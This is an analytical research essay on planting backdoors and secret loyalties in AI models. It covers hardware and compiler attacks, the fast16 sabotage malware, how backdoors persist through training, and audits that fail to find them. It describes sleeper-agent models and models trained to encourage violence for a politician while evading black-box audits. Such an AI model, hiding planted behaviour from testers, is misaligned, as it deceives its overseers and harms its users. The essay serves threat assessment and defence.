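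The simplest version worked on every triggered image in all four test datasets. Without the malicious chip, the same model misclassified fewer than 1% of them. Two standard backdoor detectors found nothing, because they look for a trigger that makes the model misclassify, and the trigger rarely did that without the chip. Fine-tuning and pruning (deleting less important parts of the model) didn't remove the backdoor either.

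This attack also depends on having the finished model. In one scenario, the victim trains a clean model and hands it to a malicious manufacturer, who alters the neurons and adds matching circuits. A frontier developer normally buys chips designed long before, and has no reason to send the manufacturer its weights. *HAMLOCK* covers custom chips for small devices and excludes general-purpose GPUs. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that he expects the mechanism to work for language models on custom accelerators, and that his group is developing such attacks. The group has so far published results only for image classifiers.

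*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* also combines a prepared model with a hardware fault. The attacker plants the backdoor in advance, then triggers it by disturbing a microcontroller with an electromagnetic pulse or a brief change in voltage. The paper compares this with 17 earlier physical-fault attacks on neural-network hardware and classes none of them as targeted, although two had partial control over the output. Even during inference, physical faults have mostly been used to make models produce wrong outputs.

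### Malicious models on ordinary hardware

Other backdoors use hardware that nobody has tampered with. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In an example from *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, a calculation whose exact answer is 1 comes out as about 0.99999994 on NVIDIA's A100 GPU and 0.99999905 on its H100.

The attacker adjusts an image classifier's weights until the two highest-scoring labels for a chosen image are almost tied. Suppose the correct label leads by a margin $m$ on one GPU, and moving to another GPU changes the difference between the scores by $\varepsilon$. If

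$$m+\varepsilon<0$$

the other GPU gives the wrong label. For nearly every pair of GPUs tested, this worked about 94% of the time or more, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The exception was a pair that gave identical results. But each backdoor covers one chosen image, and the attack became unreliable when the researchers tried to include more than four in the same model.

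Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, did something similar with language models of 1 to 3 billion weights. Their backdoor works only after compilation, in which software reorganises a model's calculations to make it run faster. A developer who tests the model before compiling it sees normal answers, while the compiled version gives the attacker's answers about 90% of the time on average. One variant needs no trigger in the input but works only for inputs chosen in advance. The other works on any input once a trigger is added, but the trigger consists of internal numbers rather than words, so someone who can only type text might be unable to enter it.

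In both attacks, someone has already changed the weights, and the ordinary hardware or compiler only determines when the change has an effect. These attacks therefore don't help an implant's makers get a behaviour into a frontier model, though they might help hide one from testers who use different machines.

The compiler can also be malicious. *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System* (Schneier, 2022) describes ImpNet, a backdoor added to a clean model during compilation. Ross Anderson, one of the researchers, explained that the compiler detects the type of model, such as image or text, and adds a suitable trigger. This attacker needs to know much less about the weights, but a compiler, unlike a chip, receives the model's whole structure in readable form.

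### Why inference is the easier target

An attacker with a copy of a finished model can try thousands of changes, keep the best and check that the model still behaves normally. The same changes will work on the target because its weights are identical. A change made during training has to work while the weights are still being updated and survive the remaining updates, while one made during inference only has to last until the model gives its answer.

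The amount of information the attacker has to store is also tiny. With 5 trillion weights of 16 bits each, a model has $8\times10^{13}$ bits, and identifying one of them takes 47 bits of information. A list of 50 positions would need

$$50\times47 = 2{,}350\ \text{bits}$$

or about 300 bytes. The prepared weight change that Ersoy and colleagues used to attack the fine-tuning of a model with a billion weights would take up nearly half a gigabyte. It is unclear whether 50 flips would do anything useful to a frontier model, but storing them would not be the problem.

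An attacker can also test a backdoor in a machine that serves the public by entering the trigger as a customer would and reading the answer. An implant in an air-gapped training cluster offers no comparable way to check whether it works.

Training does give attackers one advantage, because poisoned data lets them leave the weight changes to the training process. During inference, they have to calculate the changes themselves or override the model's output. For a private frontier model, they would probably have to steal the weights first.

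### What happens when the model moves

The attacks differ in what remains if someone copies the stored weights to an ordinary machine:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Result on an ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | The chip | The model behaves normally |
| Tol and colleagues | The weights in memory, but not the stored file | The model behaves normally |
| *HAMLOCK* | The model and the chip | The altered neurons remain, but the model classifies correctly |
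| *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* | The stored weights | The backdoor remains and acts on the selected type of GPU |
| Wang and colleagues | The stored weights | The backdoor remains and acts after compilation |

Tol and colleagues note that their backdoor disappears when the program unloads the model from memory. Yan and colleagues call their bit-flip attack persistent, but if it alters only the weights in memory, reloading a clean file should undo it too. A backdoor built into a chip's circuitry lasts longer, but it affects only models that run on that chip.

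An attacker who wants to influence a whole service would therefore need many infected chips. Suppose each copy of a 5-trillion-weight model occupies 34 chips, and a random 1% of all chips are infected. The share of copies with at least one infected chip is

$$1-0.99^{34}\approx 29\%$$

Steering would then reach at most 29% of users' requests, and only if an infected chip could work from any position in the model. If the chip had to hold one particular part of the weights, the share would fall to 1%. A low share matters less for a backdoor, because the attacker can keep sending the trigger until it reaches an infected copy. In the 29% case, the chance that at least one of ten tries would succeed is about 97%.

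Limited reach can even help an attacker. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put a dormant trojan in every car but load the dangerous weights into only a few chosen ones. An attacker with one target, such as a particular ministry or bank, would probably prefer this to a backdoor in every copy of a model, where any tester might find it.

Training remains a more attractive target for an attacker who can't get hardware into the places where the model will run. A state might be able to tamper with one shipment of training chips but have no access to a rival's military computers. It could also want to influence an openly released model, which thousands of organisations will run on their own machines. A backdoor in the weights would reach all of them and would remain even if every chip were replaced, provided it had survived post-training and testing.

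Attackers who want to give a model a secret loyalty also have a strong reason to tamper with training rather than with the hardware that runs the finished model. The loyalty would have to work wherever the model runs, including on machines the attacker has never touched. A few flipped bits can make a model favour one soft drink, but that is a narrow change.

Inference is part of training in reinforcement learning, where the developer runs the model to produce answers and then trains it on the ones that score well. Hardware that altered those answers would change the training data and could therefore affect the weights. Warnecke and colleagues, Tol and colleagues and *HAMLOCK* all measured what a model did on compromised hardware, but none of them trained a model on the outputs.

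## What the implant would have to know in advance

An implant in an air-gapped training cluster has to contain everything it needs when it is installed. A hidden circuit in an inference chip, by contrast, can stay inactive until its makers have copied the finished model and worked out what to change. How much the makers of a training implant must know in advance depends on what they want it to do and where in the computation it acts.

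| Outcome | What the makers must know beforehand |
|---|---|
| Disruption | That the part will be in use during the run |
| Degradation | Roughly how large an error the run can absorb without visible trouble, which depends partly on the number format |
| Steering or a backdoor, by substituting text | The form the text takes at that point in the data's path, and how much poison is enough |
| Steering or a backdoor, by changing gradients or weights | The number format, the layout of the model across the chips, the software version, the stage of the run, and the change to the current weights that would produce the behaviour |

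A spy could in principle steal most of the information in the last row, because the developer settles it in plans and code before the run. But the change to the weights can't be stolen in advance, because it depends on the random starting values and on everything the model has learned by that point in the run. Substituting text avoids this difficulty because ordinary training computes the change.

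A targeted attack has to act during the right training run, and that run is hard to identify from inside a chip. A developer may use the same chips for small experiments, trial runs and finished models, and the arithmetic is much the same in all of them. Acting on every run would mean tampering with models that nobody will release, and would give engineers more chances to notice the implant. The implant could be set to start on a fixed date instead, but it might then miss the run if the schedule slipped.

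### From bits to behaviour

The bits that pass through a component carry no labels. Here is one string of 16 bits, 0100000001001001, under four readings that a training cluster might use, and what happens to each if an implant flips the last bit:

| How the software reads the bits | Value | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| One BF16 number | 3.140625 | 3.125 |
| One FP16 number | about 2.1426 | about 2.1406 |
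| Two FP8 numbers (in the variant with three fraction bits) | 2 and 4.5 | 2 and 4 |
| The number of a token in the vocabulary | 16,457 | 16,456 |

The implant's makers may plan for a bit flip that changes a BF16 value by 0.5%. If the developer has switched to FP8, the same flip changes a value by 11%. If the bits are a token number, the flip replaces one piece of text with another that may be unrelated.

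Knowing the format lets the implant's makers read a number, but they also need to know what it represents. The 3.140625 could be a weight, an entry in a gradient, or an intermediate result that the chip will soon discard. If it is a weight, they need to know where it belongs in the model. Developers split each layer's table of weights across many chips, and a different split puts different weights in the same place on a chip.

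Even someone who knows a weight's position can't tell from it what the weight does, because that differs from one training run to the next. An engineer with the complete source code could say which layer a weight belongs to, but not what would happen if it changed. To learn that, someone has to study the trained weights.

Formats and layouts also change between an implant's design and its use. Much of training has moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, and an implant built for the older format would misread the newer one. As a rough guide to the pace, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on how developers can protect their know-how, cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, if the implant's design were fixed two years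 before a run, the computation needed would fall to an eighth in that time. Some of that reduction comes from changes to model design and training, which the implant's makers would have had to predict.

### How fast16 falsified calculations

Someone, almost certainly a state, solved a problem like this twenty years ago. *fast16* (2026), published in April by the security company SentinelOne, analyzes sabotage software whose main parts date from 2005. It describes a driver, a low-level piece of Windows software, that intercepted programs as the computer read them from disk and altered their code on the way into memory.

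It looked only at programs built with Intel's compiler and compared their code with 101 rules. Each rule described a short sequence of bytes, and some had gaps so they could match several variants of the same instructions. When SentinelOne ran the rules against a large collection of software from the period, fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. All were tools for precise calculation in fields such as civil engineering and physics. One piece of the injected code scaled the values in three internal arrays, which changed the program's results.

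The researchers had the complete code and could work out exactly how it changed the numbers, but not what the numbers represented. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, a blogger's independent analysis, went further and reconstructed the curve that the malware imposed on the results. The curve left values unchanged in one region, reduced them linearly in another and held them constant in a third. The analysis could not establish whether the quantity on the axis was a pressure, a time or something else.

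In May, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified the malware's targets as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two commercial programs for simulating crashes, impacts and explosions. The Institute for Science and International Security, a group that studies nuclear weapons programmes, helped Symantec write the paper. The malware acted only in full-scale simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches that density only under the shock of an implosion.

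In one of its methods, the malware reduced the reported pressure along a slope that would reach 1% of the true value at twice that density. For a density $\rho$ in between, this works out as

$$P_{\text{reported}} = P_{\text{true}}\left(1-0.99\,\frac{\rho-30}{30}\right)$$

Just past the threshold the change is slight, and at a density of 33 the reported pressure is about 10% too low. Other methods targeted other versions of the software and ended at between 8% and 42% of the true value.

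Repeating the calculation on another computer would have exposed the errors. SentinelOne thinks the makers designed fast16 to copy itself to other machines on the same network so that a second calculation would be wrong in the same way. It also did not install itself if it found any of 18 security products. These were presumably the products its makers expected to find, so they also had to know what security software the target used.

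### What nobody knows about it

The victim's identity is an inference. David Albright, the physicist who heads the institute, told Zero Day in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that the timing, the access and the focus on uranium point to Iran, though he could not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. The evidence for who made the malware is also indirect. A leaked US National Security Agency tool lists the driver by name, with an instruction to operators to leave it alone, which suggests that the driver belonged to the agency or an ally. The malware may also have targeted a third program that nobody has identified.

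Its effect is even less certain. Albright thinks the engineers saw pressures that were too low, concluded that their design had failed, and wasted time on a problem that did not exist. But when Symantec tested the malware, the simulated material compressed more than it should have. Symantec leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or just odd results. Even after analysts obtained the code and identified the physics, it is unclear whether the victims were misled, or in which direction.

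It is also unclear how noticeable the tampering was. Albright says engineers would probably not have found reductions of 1% to 5% unusual. By the formula above, the malware's reductions leave that range at a density of 31.5. Symantec thinks an expert could have noticed inconsistencies, because a single changed output no longer matches the other values that depend on it.

### How far the precedent carries

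fast16 shows that a capable state can learn enough about someone else's private calculations to falsify them selectively, and can keep the tool out of public view for two decades. The part that altered the physics was small. Reversemode puts it at 1,104 bytes of code and 170 bytes of settings. By comparison, Ersoy and colleagues' weight change for a billion-weight model took up nearly half a gigabyte.

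The malware's physics could be compact because its quantities had fixed meanings. A density of 30 means the same thing on every computer and in every version of the program. Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, which carries the institute's analysis, describes the check for explosives as a way to narrow the search before the malware looked for a material far denser than commercial users normally study. The values inside a half-trained language model have no such fixed meanings. What a value of 30 in some layer represents depends on the training run, and may be different a week later.

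The malware's makers could also test it in advance. LS-DYNA has been sold commercially since the 1980s, so they could presumably get the same versions as their target, run similar simulations and compare the results with and without the malware. A frontier developer's training code is not for sale, and a realistic test of an implant would require another frontier run.

The task was also simpler, because fast16 only had to make a program report wrong numbers. The conditions that triggered it were elaborate, but they were part of the malware, so a clean computer would have given the right answer. A backdoor in a model requires the implant to put both the condition and the behaviour into the weights, where they must remain after the implant has stopped. In this respect fast16 is more like the hardware attacks on finished models than an attack on training.

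It was also software, so its makers could replace it. The 101 rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the two programs. Symantec found signs that the makers added rules for an older build after adding rules for a newer one. Perhaps the engineers blamed the software for their strange results and went back to an earlier version, and the makers then added rules for it. Zero Day raises the possibility that the makers received new intelligence each time the engineers switched versions.

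A hardware implant cannot follow its target like this, and its design can become obsolete. The fast16 driver does not run on Windows 7, which Microsoft released four years after the makers compiled the driver. They could have written a new driver, but an attacker whose chips had a similar incompatibility would have to manufacture another shipment.

### One attempt and no feedback

Being able to revise an attack matters a great deal when its makers are unsure of the details. Suppose a targeted change depends on five facts about a run, and the makers have an 80% chance of guessing each one correctly. If the guesses are independent, everything is right with probability

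$$p = 0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

With one attempt, they fail two times in three. If they could try ten versions, each with the same independent chance, the probability that at least one works would be

$$1-(1-p)^{10} \approx 0.98$$

This overstates the chances of the campaign with ten versions, because the victim might notice one of the failures. But it also leaves out what the implant's makers could learn from failing. If they can see that the number format was wrong, they only have to fix that.

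No document states the right strength, so it is harder to guess than the right format. Even identical poisoning recipes gave very different success rates.

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, suggests that states also prefer to know how an attack will work before they launch it. According to Zero Day, its developers tested the sabotage in the United States in early 2006, showed the results to President Bush, and updated the code that May. It crossed the air gap to the Iranian machines in the autumn of 2007 with the help of a Dutch mole, who installed it.

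### Shared software and formats

A defender can overstate how much an implant's makers would have to guess. A chip's designer decides which number formats it supports and usually writes much of the software that runs on it. Many developers also build on the same open-source libraries, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that most AI development relies on open-source software. A malicious chip vendor would therefore know much about its customers' arithmetic without spying, and far more than an outsider who had to alter a part in transit.

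This knowledge can become outdated when a new version of a library performs the same calculation in a different order or arranges the data differently. For example, fast16 needed a separate group of rules for each build of two programs, even though the programs kept doing the same job. Supporting many versions takes little storage if each needs only a few more rules, but much more if each needs its own prepared weight change. Ten changes like the one for the billion-weight model would take up almost 5 gigabytes, and none of them would work on a model that started from different random weights.

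Relying on what all customers share also increases the risk of exposure. An implant that reacts to a pattern in everybody's training software will react in universities, in rival laboratories and on the test benches of people who study faulty chips, some of whom compare results bit by bit. Recognizing a narrower pattern would reduce this risk, as it did for fast16, but the makers would then need the private details they had tried to do without by relying on shared software.

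The argument is strongest against a developer that starts from a public model, because the implant's makers could download the weights and learn in advance what they do as well as how the software stores them. Frontier developers start from their own private models. The makers could learn the format and part of the layout of those weights from shared software, but not what the weights do, which is the hardest question.

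### Spies and insiders

People at the developer know much of what shared software doesn't reveal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an adversary could acquire a developer's techniques, based on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts. They write about theft rather than sabotage, but a training configuration would leak through the same channels. A recipe may exist in code, internal documents and the memories of the people who wrote it, so a thief can hack a laptop, copy a document or strike up a conversation at a conference. Outside vendors and former employees may also hold information.

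The experts thought even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit several of these channels: exposed passwords, badly configured systems, indiscreet former employees and compromised software packages. They thought compromising a hardware supply chain was much harder for weak attackers, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a lasting presence. An organisation that can install an implant can therefore probably also learn a good deal about the target cluster.

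However, the makers of an implant most need exact details, such as how the developer divides each layer and which version of each library the run will use, and these are not the easiest secrets to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. A thief who wants to build a better model can work with the gist of an idea. The details an implant requires are harder to steal because there is more to copy, but they are also harder to guard because more engineers need access to them.

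Stolen information helps only if it arrives before the makers finish the implant and is still correct when the run begins. A spy who learns after installation that the plans have changed cannot update the implant unless an accomplice can reach the machines.

Tampering with parts late in the supply chain would shorten the gap. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national programme to protect American AI, calls for the government to map shipping routes and handling procedures for AI hardware to find the points where someone could tamper with it. An attacker at one of those points could use more recent information than a chip designer could, but would have to change a finished part, which probably leaves clearer traces than a flaw in the original design.

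Every source adds risk as well as knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information so that few people know the whole recipe, which would force an attacker to recruit several. If each accomplice has a 5% chance per year of getting caught, the chance that at least one of three gets caught within two years is

$$1-0.95^{3\times 2}\approx 26\%$$

The percentage is invented, but the risk grows with every extra person and every year of waiting, and hardware involves a lot of waiting.

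An insider who can report the exact layout of a run may make the implant unnecessary, because they may also be able to change the run's code or data themselves, with current information and a chance to check the result. Nevo wants developers to harden every interface to the weights so that no insider acting alone can modify the weights. An insider with read-only access might still help an implant's makers attack a developer that had done this, but otherwise the state would do better to let the insider carry out the attack.

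### Adapting inside the cluster

An implant might need less advance knowledge if it could collect the missing facts during the run. fast16 did a little of this. According to Reversemode, it read a starting value from the running simulation, multiplied it by five, and waited for the simulation to pass the result. It then used the highest value it had seen so far to set the slope of its false curve, and kept the curve fixed from then on. Its makers therefore had to know which numbers to read and what shape the false curve should have, but not the numbers in any particular simulation.

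An implant could plausibly set the size of its errors in a similar way, by scaling them to the values passing through it. That would help with degradation, where the makers mainly need to know how much error the run will tolerate. The implant might also identify the number format, since reading the bits in the wrong format tends to produce implausible values.

The implant would have much more trouble finding out what the weights do. Two groups of professional analysts studied the fast16 code without time pressure and could not tell what its numbers represented, even though they were ordinary physical quantities in a commercial program. Zero Day reports that one of SentinelOne's researchers had failed for years to decipher the sample before he and a colleague turned to AI. AI may well help an implant's makers analyse stolen code before they build anything. But to use AI inside the cluster,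 the implant would have to either carry its own model, which would take up gigabytes even if it were small, or use the developer's chips.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's malicious training code adapted to models that were unknown when it was written, but it relied on the training software to compute the gradients it needed. An implant without that help would have to run tests on the developer's chips to get the feedback its makers cannot supply, and every test would add computation and network traffic that the developer had not scheduled.

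## Whether a planted behaviour would survive later training and testing

A behaviour that an implant puts into a model's weights partway through pretraining must survive weeks or months of further training, as well as the developer's tests before release. An implant that keeps working can renew the behaviour until pretraining ends, so post-training is harder to survive, especially if the developer does it on other machines.

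### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so later training on it has few chances to correct a backdoor. To correct it directly, the developer would have to train the model on prompts that contain the trigger, but doesn't know what the trigger is.

Clean training can still weaken a backdoor by accident, because the same weights handle prompts with and without the trigger. Let $L_b$ be the loss on triggered prompts paired with the planted response, so that a low $L_b$ means a strong backdoor, and let $L_c$ be the loss on clean data. After one small step of training on clean data,

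$$L_b(w-\eta\nabla L_c)\approx L_b(w)-\eta\,\nabla L_b\cdot\nabla L_c$$

If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is close to zero and the backdoor barely changes. If they point in opposite directions, the clean step weakens the backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that backdoors in coding agents survived better when the gradients conflicted less and when the backdoor was initially stronger.

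Steering lacks this protection, because later training will often include clean text on the subject of the bias.

### Further pretraining

Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps to test how long their language-switching backdoor would last. Its success rate started near 100% and fell slowly. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the clean training removed about the same number of percentage points. If that pattern held in a frontier run, going from a thousand clean steps to a million would be only ten doublings. How fast the success rate fell also depended on how they had distributed the poison, but they compared only three distributions and drew no general rule.

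Clean pretraining also made the backdoor respond more precisely to its trigger. Just after poisoning, similar phrases sometimes set it off, but this soon became rare. A backdoor planted early in a run may therefore be harder for testers to find by accident than one planted at the end.

### Post-training

Much of the concern about persistent backdoors goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave well in most contexts but badly when a trigger appeared, which could be as innocuous as the current year in the model's instructions. Such models therefore pass standard safety evaluations, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out.

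According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. This sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour from testers without removing it. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors after pretraining by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and an implant's makers couldn't count on that much access.

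Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted behaviours during pretraining instead. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then put the models through supervised fine-tuning and a stage that trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. Three of their four attacks had a measurable effect afterwards:

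- A trigger that produces gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts, and also survived with a hundredth of the poison.
- A trigger that makes the model repeat its private instructions survived.
- An untriggered preference, such as for one brand of printer over another, survived.
- A trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests did not.

The printer preference is evidence that steering can survive post-training too. But Zhang and colleagues counted a success whenever the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative, so even a slight preference counted.

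Post-training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it had plenty of opportunity to correct the behaviour planted in the failed attack, even without the trigger, whereas ordinary safety data has little to do with printers. Souly and colleagues found something similar when fine-tuning their language-switching models to answer German questions in English. For the model with 6.9 billion weights, 2,000 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had learned the switch during fine-tuning, 100 examples cut it to below 30%. None of these examples contained the trigger, but the researchers knew that the planted behaviour involved writing German and chose examples that discouraged it. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose examples this way, and Souly and colleagues say they have not tested whether the backdoors survive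 realistic post-training.

Two papers from October 2026 follow backdoors through longer training pipelines that end with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Hu and colleagues planted theirs during pretraining, while Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned finished public models to upload a file of credentials whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. This second backdoor worked in every test before clean training began.

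| Model and trigger | Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, file path | At least one success in 32 attempts | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, rare string | At least one success in 32 attempts | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion weights | Single attempts | 8% | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion weights | Single attempts | 20% | 20% |
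| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion weights | Single attempts | 7% | 8% |

Most of the gap between the 92.7% and the 20% could come from how success was measured, rather than from a difference in robustness. If every attempt had the same 20% chance of success, at least one of 32 would succeed 99.9% of the time. By the same calculation, the file-path backdoor may have worked in only about 8% of single attempts.

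Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the decline in the planted behaviour in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, and reinforcement learning changed little. This makes sense because reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts at tasks. If the trigger never appears in those tasks, the model has no occasion to produce the planted behaviour, and the reward cannot penalise it. But Zhan and colleagues ran only 150 steps of reinforcement learning, and frontier developers probably run far more. In a variant with the trigger placed early in the task, the largest model's rate of planted behaviour rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 test cases this could be chance.

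An attacker who can keep training a backdoored model before handing it over can make the backdoor much more durable. Zhan and colleagues raised the 20% to 76% this way. The makers of an implant can't do this because they don't have the model.

Evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked better in larger models, and Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors more persistent in them. Zhan and colleagues' largest model kept less of its backdoor than their mid-sized one, but the two models also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. Hu and colleagues add that many developers now train on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and that nobody knows how this stage affects poisoning.

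Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text later let users bypass the model's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, which is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. If the account is accurate, a planted trigger has already survived the full training process of a large commercial model.

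### Training a model to be secretly loyal

All the backdoors in the table produce one fixed command. In May, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tried something more flexible in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned chat models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour a particular politician. If a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model was supposed to encourage the user to act, even violently. It was supposed to behave normally with everyone else.

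The training set had about 60,000 conversations. Some showed the loyal behaviour, and others showed the model refusing when the user held no such views or when a different politician would benefit. After training, all three models acted loyally in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger the behaviour. They also did so in at most 2.5% of conversations with users who didn't hold those views and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

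Lamerton and Roger then diluted the poison with ordinary conversations. The loyalty appeared in 61.5% of the relevant test conversations when poison made up 12.5% of the data, 64.5% at 6.25%, and 55.5% at 3.125%. These differences could be due to chance. Because the researchers mixed the ordinary conversations in with the poison instead of training on clean data afterwards, their result shows that the loyalty survives dilution, but not that it would survive post-training.

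These percentages are not comparable with the 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor. Lamerton and Roger kept the amount of poison constant, at about 48,000 exposures (a conversation that the model reads twice counts as two), and lowered the percentage by adding clean data, which raised the total from about 384,000 exposures to 1.5 million. Since they never reduced the amount of poison in this test, it can't show how little would have been enough.

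Poison made up 3.125% of the training data in the loyalty experiment, about 20,000 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest models. The number of poisoned examples, 48,000, was only about 190 times their 250. Neither ratio measures how much harder a loyalty is to plant, because Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch on documents, while the loyalty experiment fine-tuned finished chat models on conversations, at a different learning rate.

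Lamerton and Roger's paper contains a better comparison, because they used the same set-up to plant a simple backdoor, in which a fixed sentence makes the model declare its love for the politician. The backdoor worked every time after 896 examples, whereas the loyalty needed the whole set of about 60,000 to reach 70%. A loyalty seems to take much more data than a simple backdoor, even when it is limited to one politician and one kind of user.

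### What audits of the finished model found

Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose a rare trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in one prompt in ten million and the developer tests the model on a million prompts. The chance that the trigger appears at all is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{10^{6}}\approx 9.5\%$$

and if the model responds to it only 8% of the time, the chance that a tester sees the planted behaviour is below 1%. A trigger that occurs naturally, such as a file path with a company's name in it, could come up much more often. General benchmarks don't help either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on such tests after pretraining, and the clean one scored 58.3%.

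Auditors can instead search for hidden behaviour deliberately. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of prompting their models into revealing the loyalty, including direct questions and starting the model's answer for it. They also used Petri, a program that holds conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour. Both kinds of audit relied only on the model's outputs, and the researchers varied how much the auditor knew:

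| What the auditor knew | Success of the five prompting methods |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also which users set off the loyalty | 0% |
| Also the politician, but not which users | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and method |

Petri could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from normal ones with any of these hints. When the hints identified both the politician and the kind of user, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations with the three main models. But the normal model with 1.5 billion weights gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, so a suspicious answer was poor evidence of loyalty in a model that small.

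These results slightly understate how well the audits worked. Each method produced only 30 answers for each model and level of knowledge, and zero successes in 30 is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. The loyalty also appeared in at most 3% of Petri's conversations with the models trained on diluted poison, so auditors often had little to find. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable.

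An auditor with no hints could try many combinations of beneficiary and condition, but the number of conversations needed grows quickly. Testing 200 plausible beneficiaries under 1,000 plausible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take four million conversations.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate random samples of 100 conversations for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. The figures were three of five at 6.25% and one of three at 3.125%. They recommend inspecting the data as a primary defence, but this would not catch text that an implant substitutes afterwards.

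### Searching inside the model

Methods that look inside a model don't depend on how the behaviour got there. Microsoft built a scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 20%. The scanner was less reliable on six models that wrote insecure code, where the planted output varies, and reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

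A scanner with this success rate would be a serious problem for an attacker, who would have perhaps one chance in eight of getting a simple backdoor past it. But the result of 36 out of 41 gives little idea of how well the scanner would detect a secret loyalty, which has no fixed output and may have no fixed trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can point investigators towards a trigger without finding it exactly. One test model repeated a hostile phrase whenever a prompt began with a deployment tag. The method put phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top of its list of suspicious prompts, although none of them set off the backdoor.

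Other researchers have trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal values. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that recognised when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, with a score above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. The researchers didn't have to know the trigger to build them. Such a probe is most useful once a model is in service, because it has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger. Lamerton and Roger note that nobody knows whether probes would work on models trained to deceive more thoroughly.

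The developer may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a specialised form of adversarial training that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. A cautious developer could apply it to every model before release, although the published results don't guarantee that a treated model is free of backdoors.

### Whether a broad loyalty is realistic

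The experiments so far mostly support the distinction Banerjee and Aarne draw between basic backdoors, which they consider feasible already, and sophisticated secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues, argues that researchers can already train open models to have secret loyalties that evade audits, which is true of narrow loyalties like those Lamerton and Roger trained. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that loyalties vary in how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses what to do. Lamerton and Roger's models responded to one kind of user with one kind of behaviour. Nobody has published a model that looks for its own opportunities to help a hidden beneficiary and keeps doing so after a full course of clean post-training.

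Planting this kind of disloyalty could plausibly be easier than it looks. A frontier model already contains information about the major governments and companies, their aims and how a disloyal employee behaves, so the attacker doesn't have to teach it any of that. The poisoned examples would only have to connect that information to a disposition to act on it. Lamerton and Roger's largest model had 32 billion weights, and a model with more knowledge might need far fewer than 60,000 examples.

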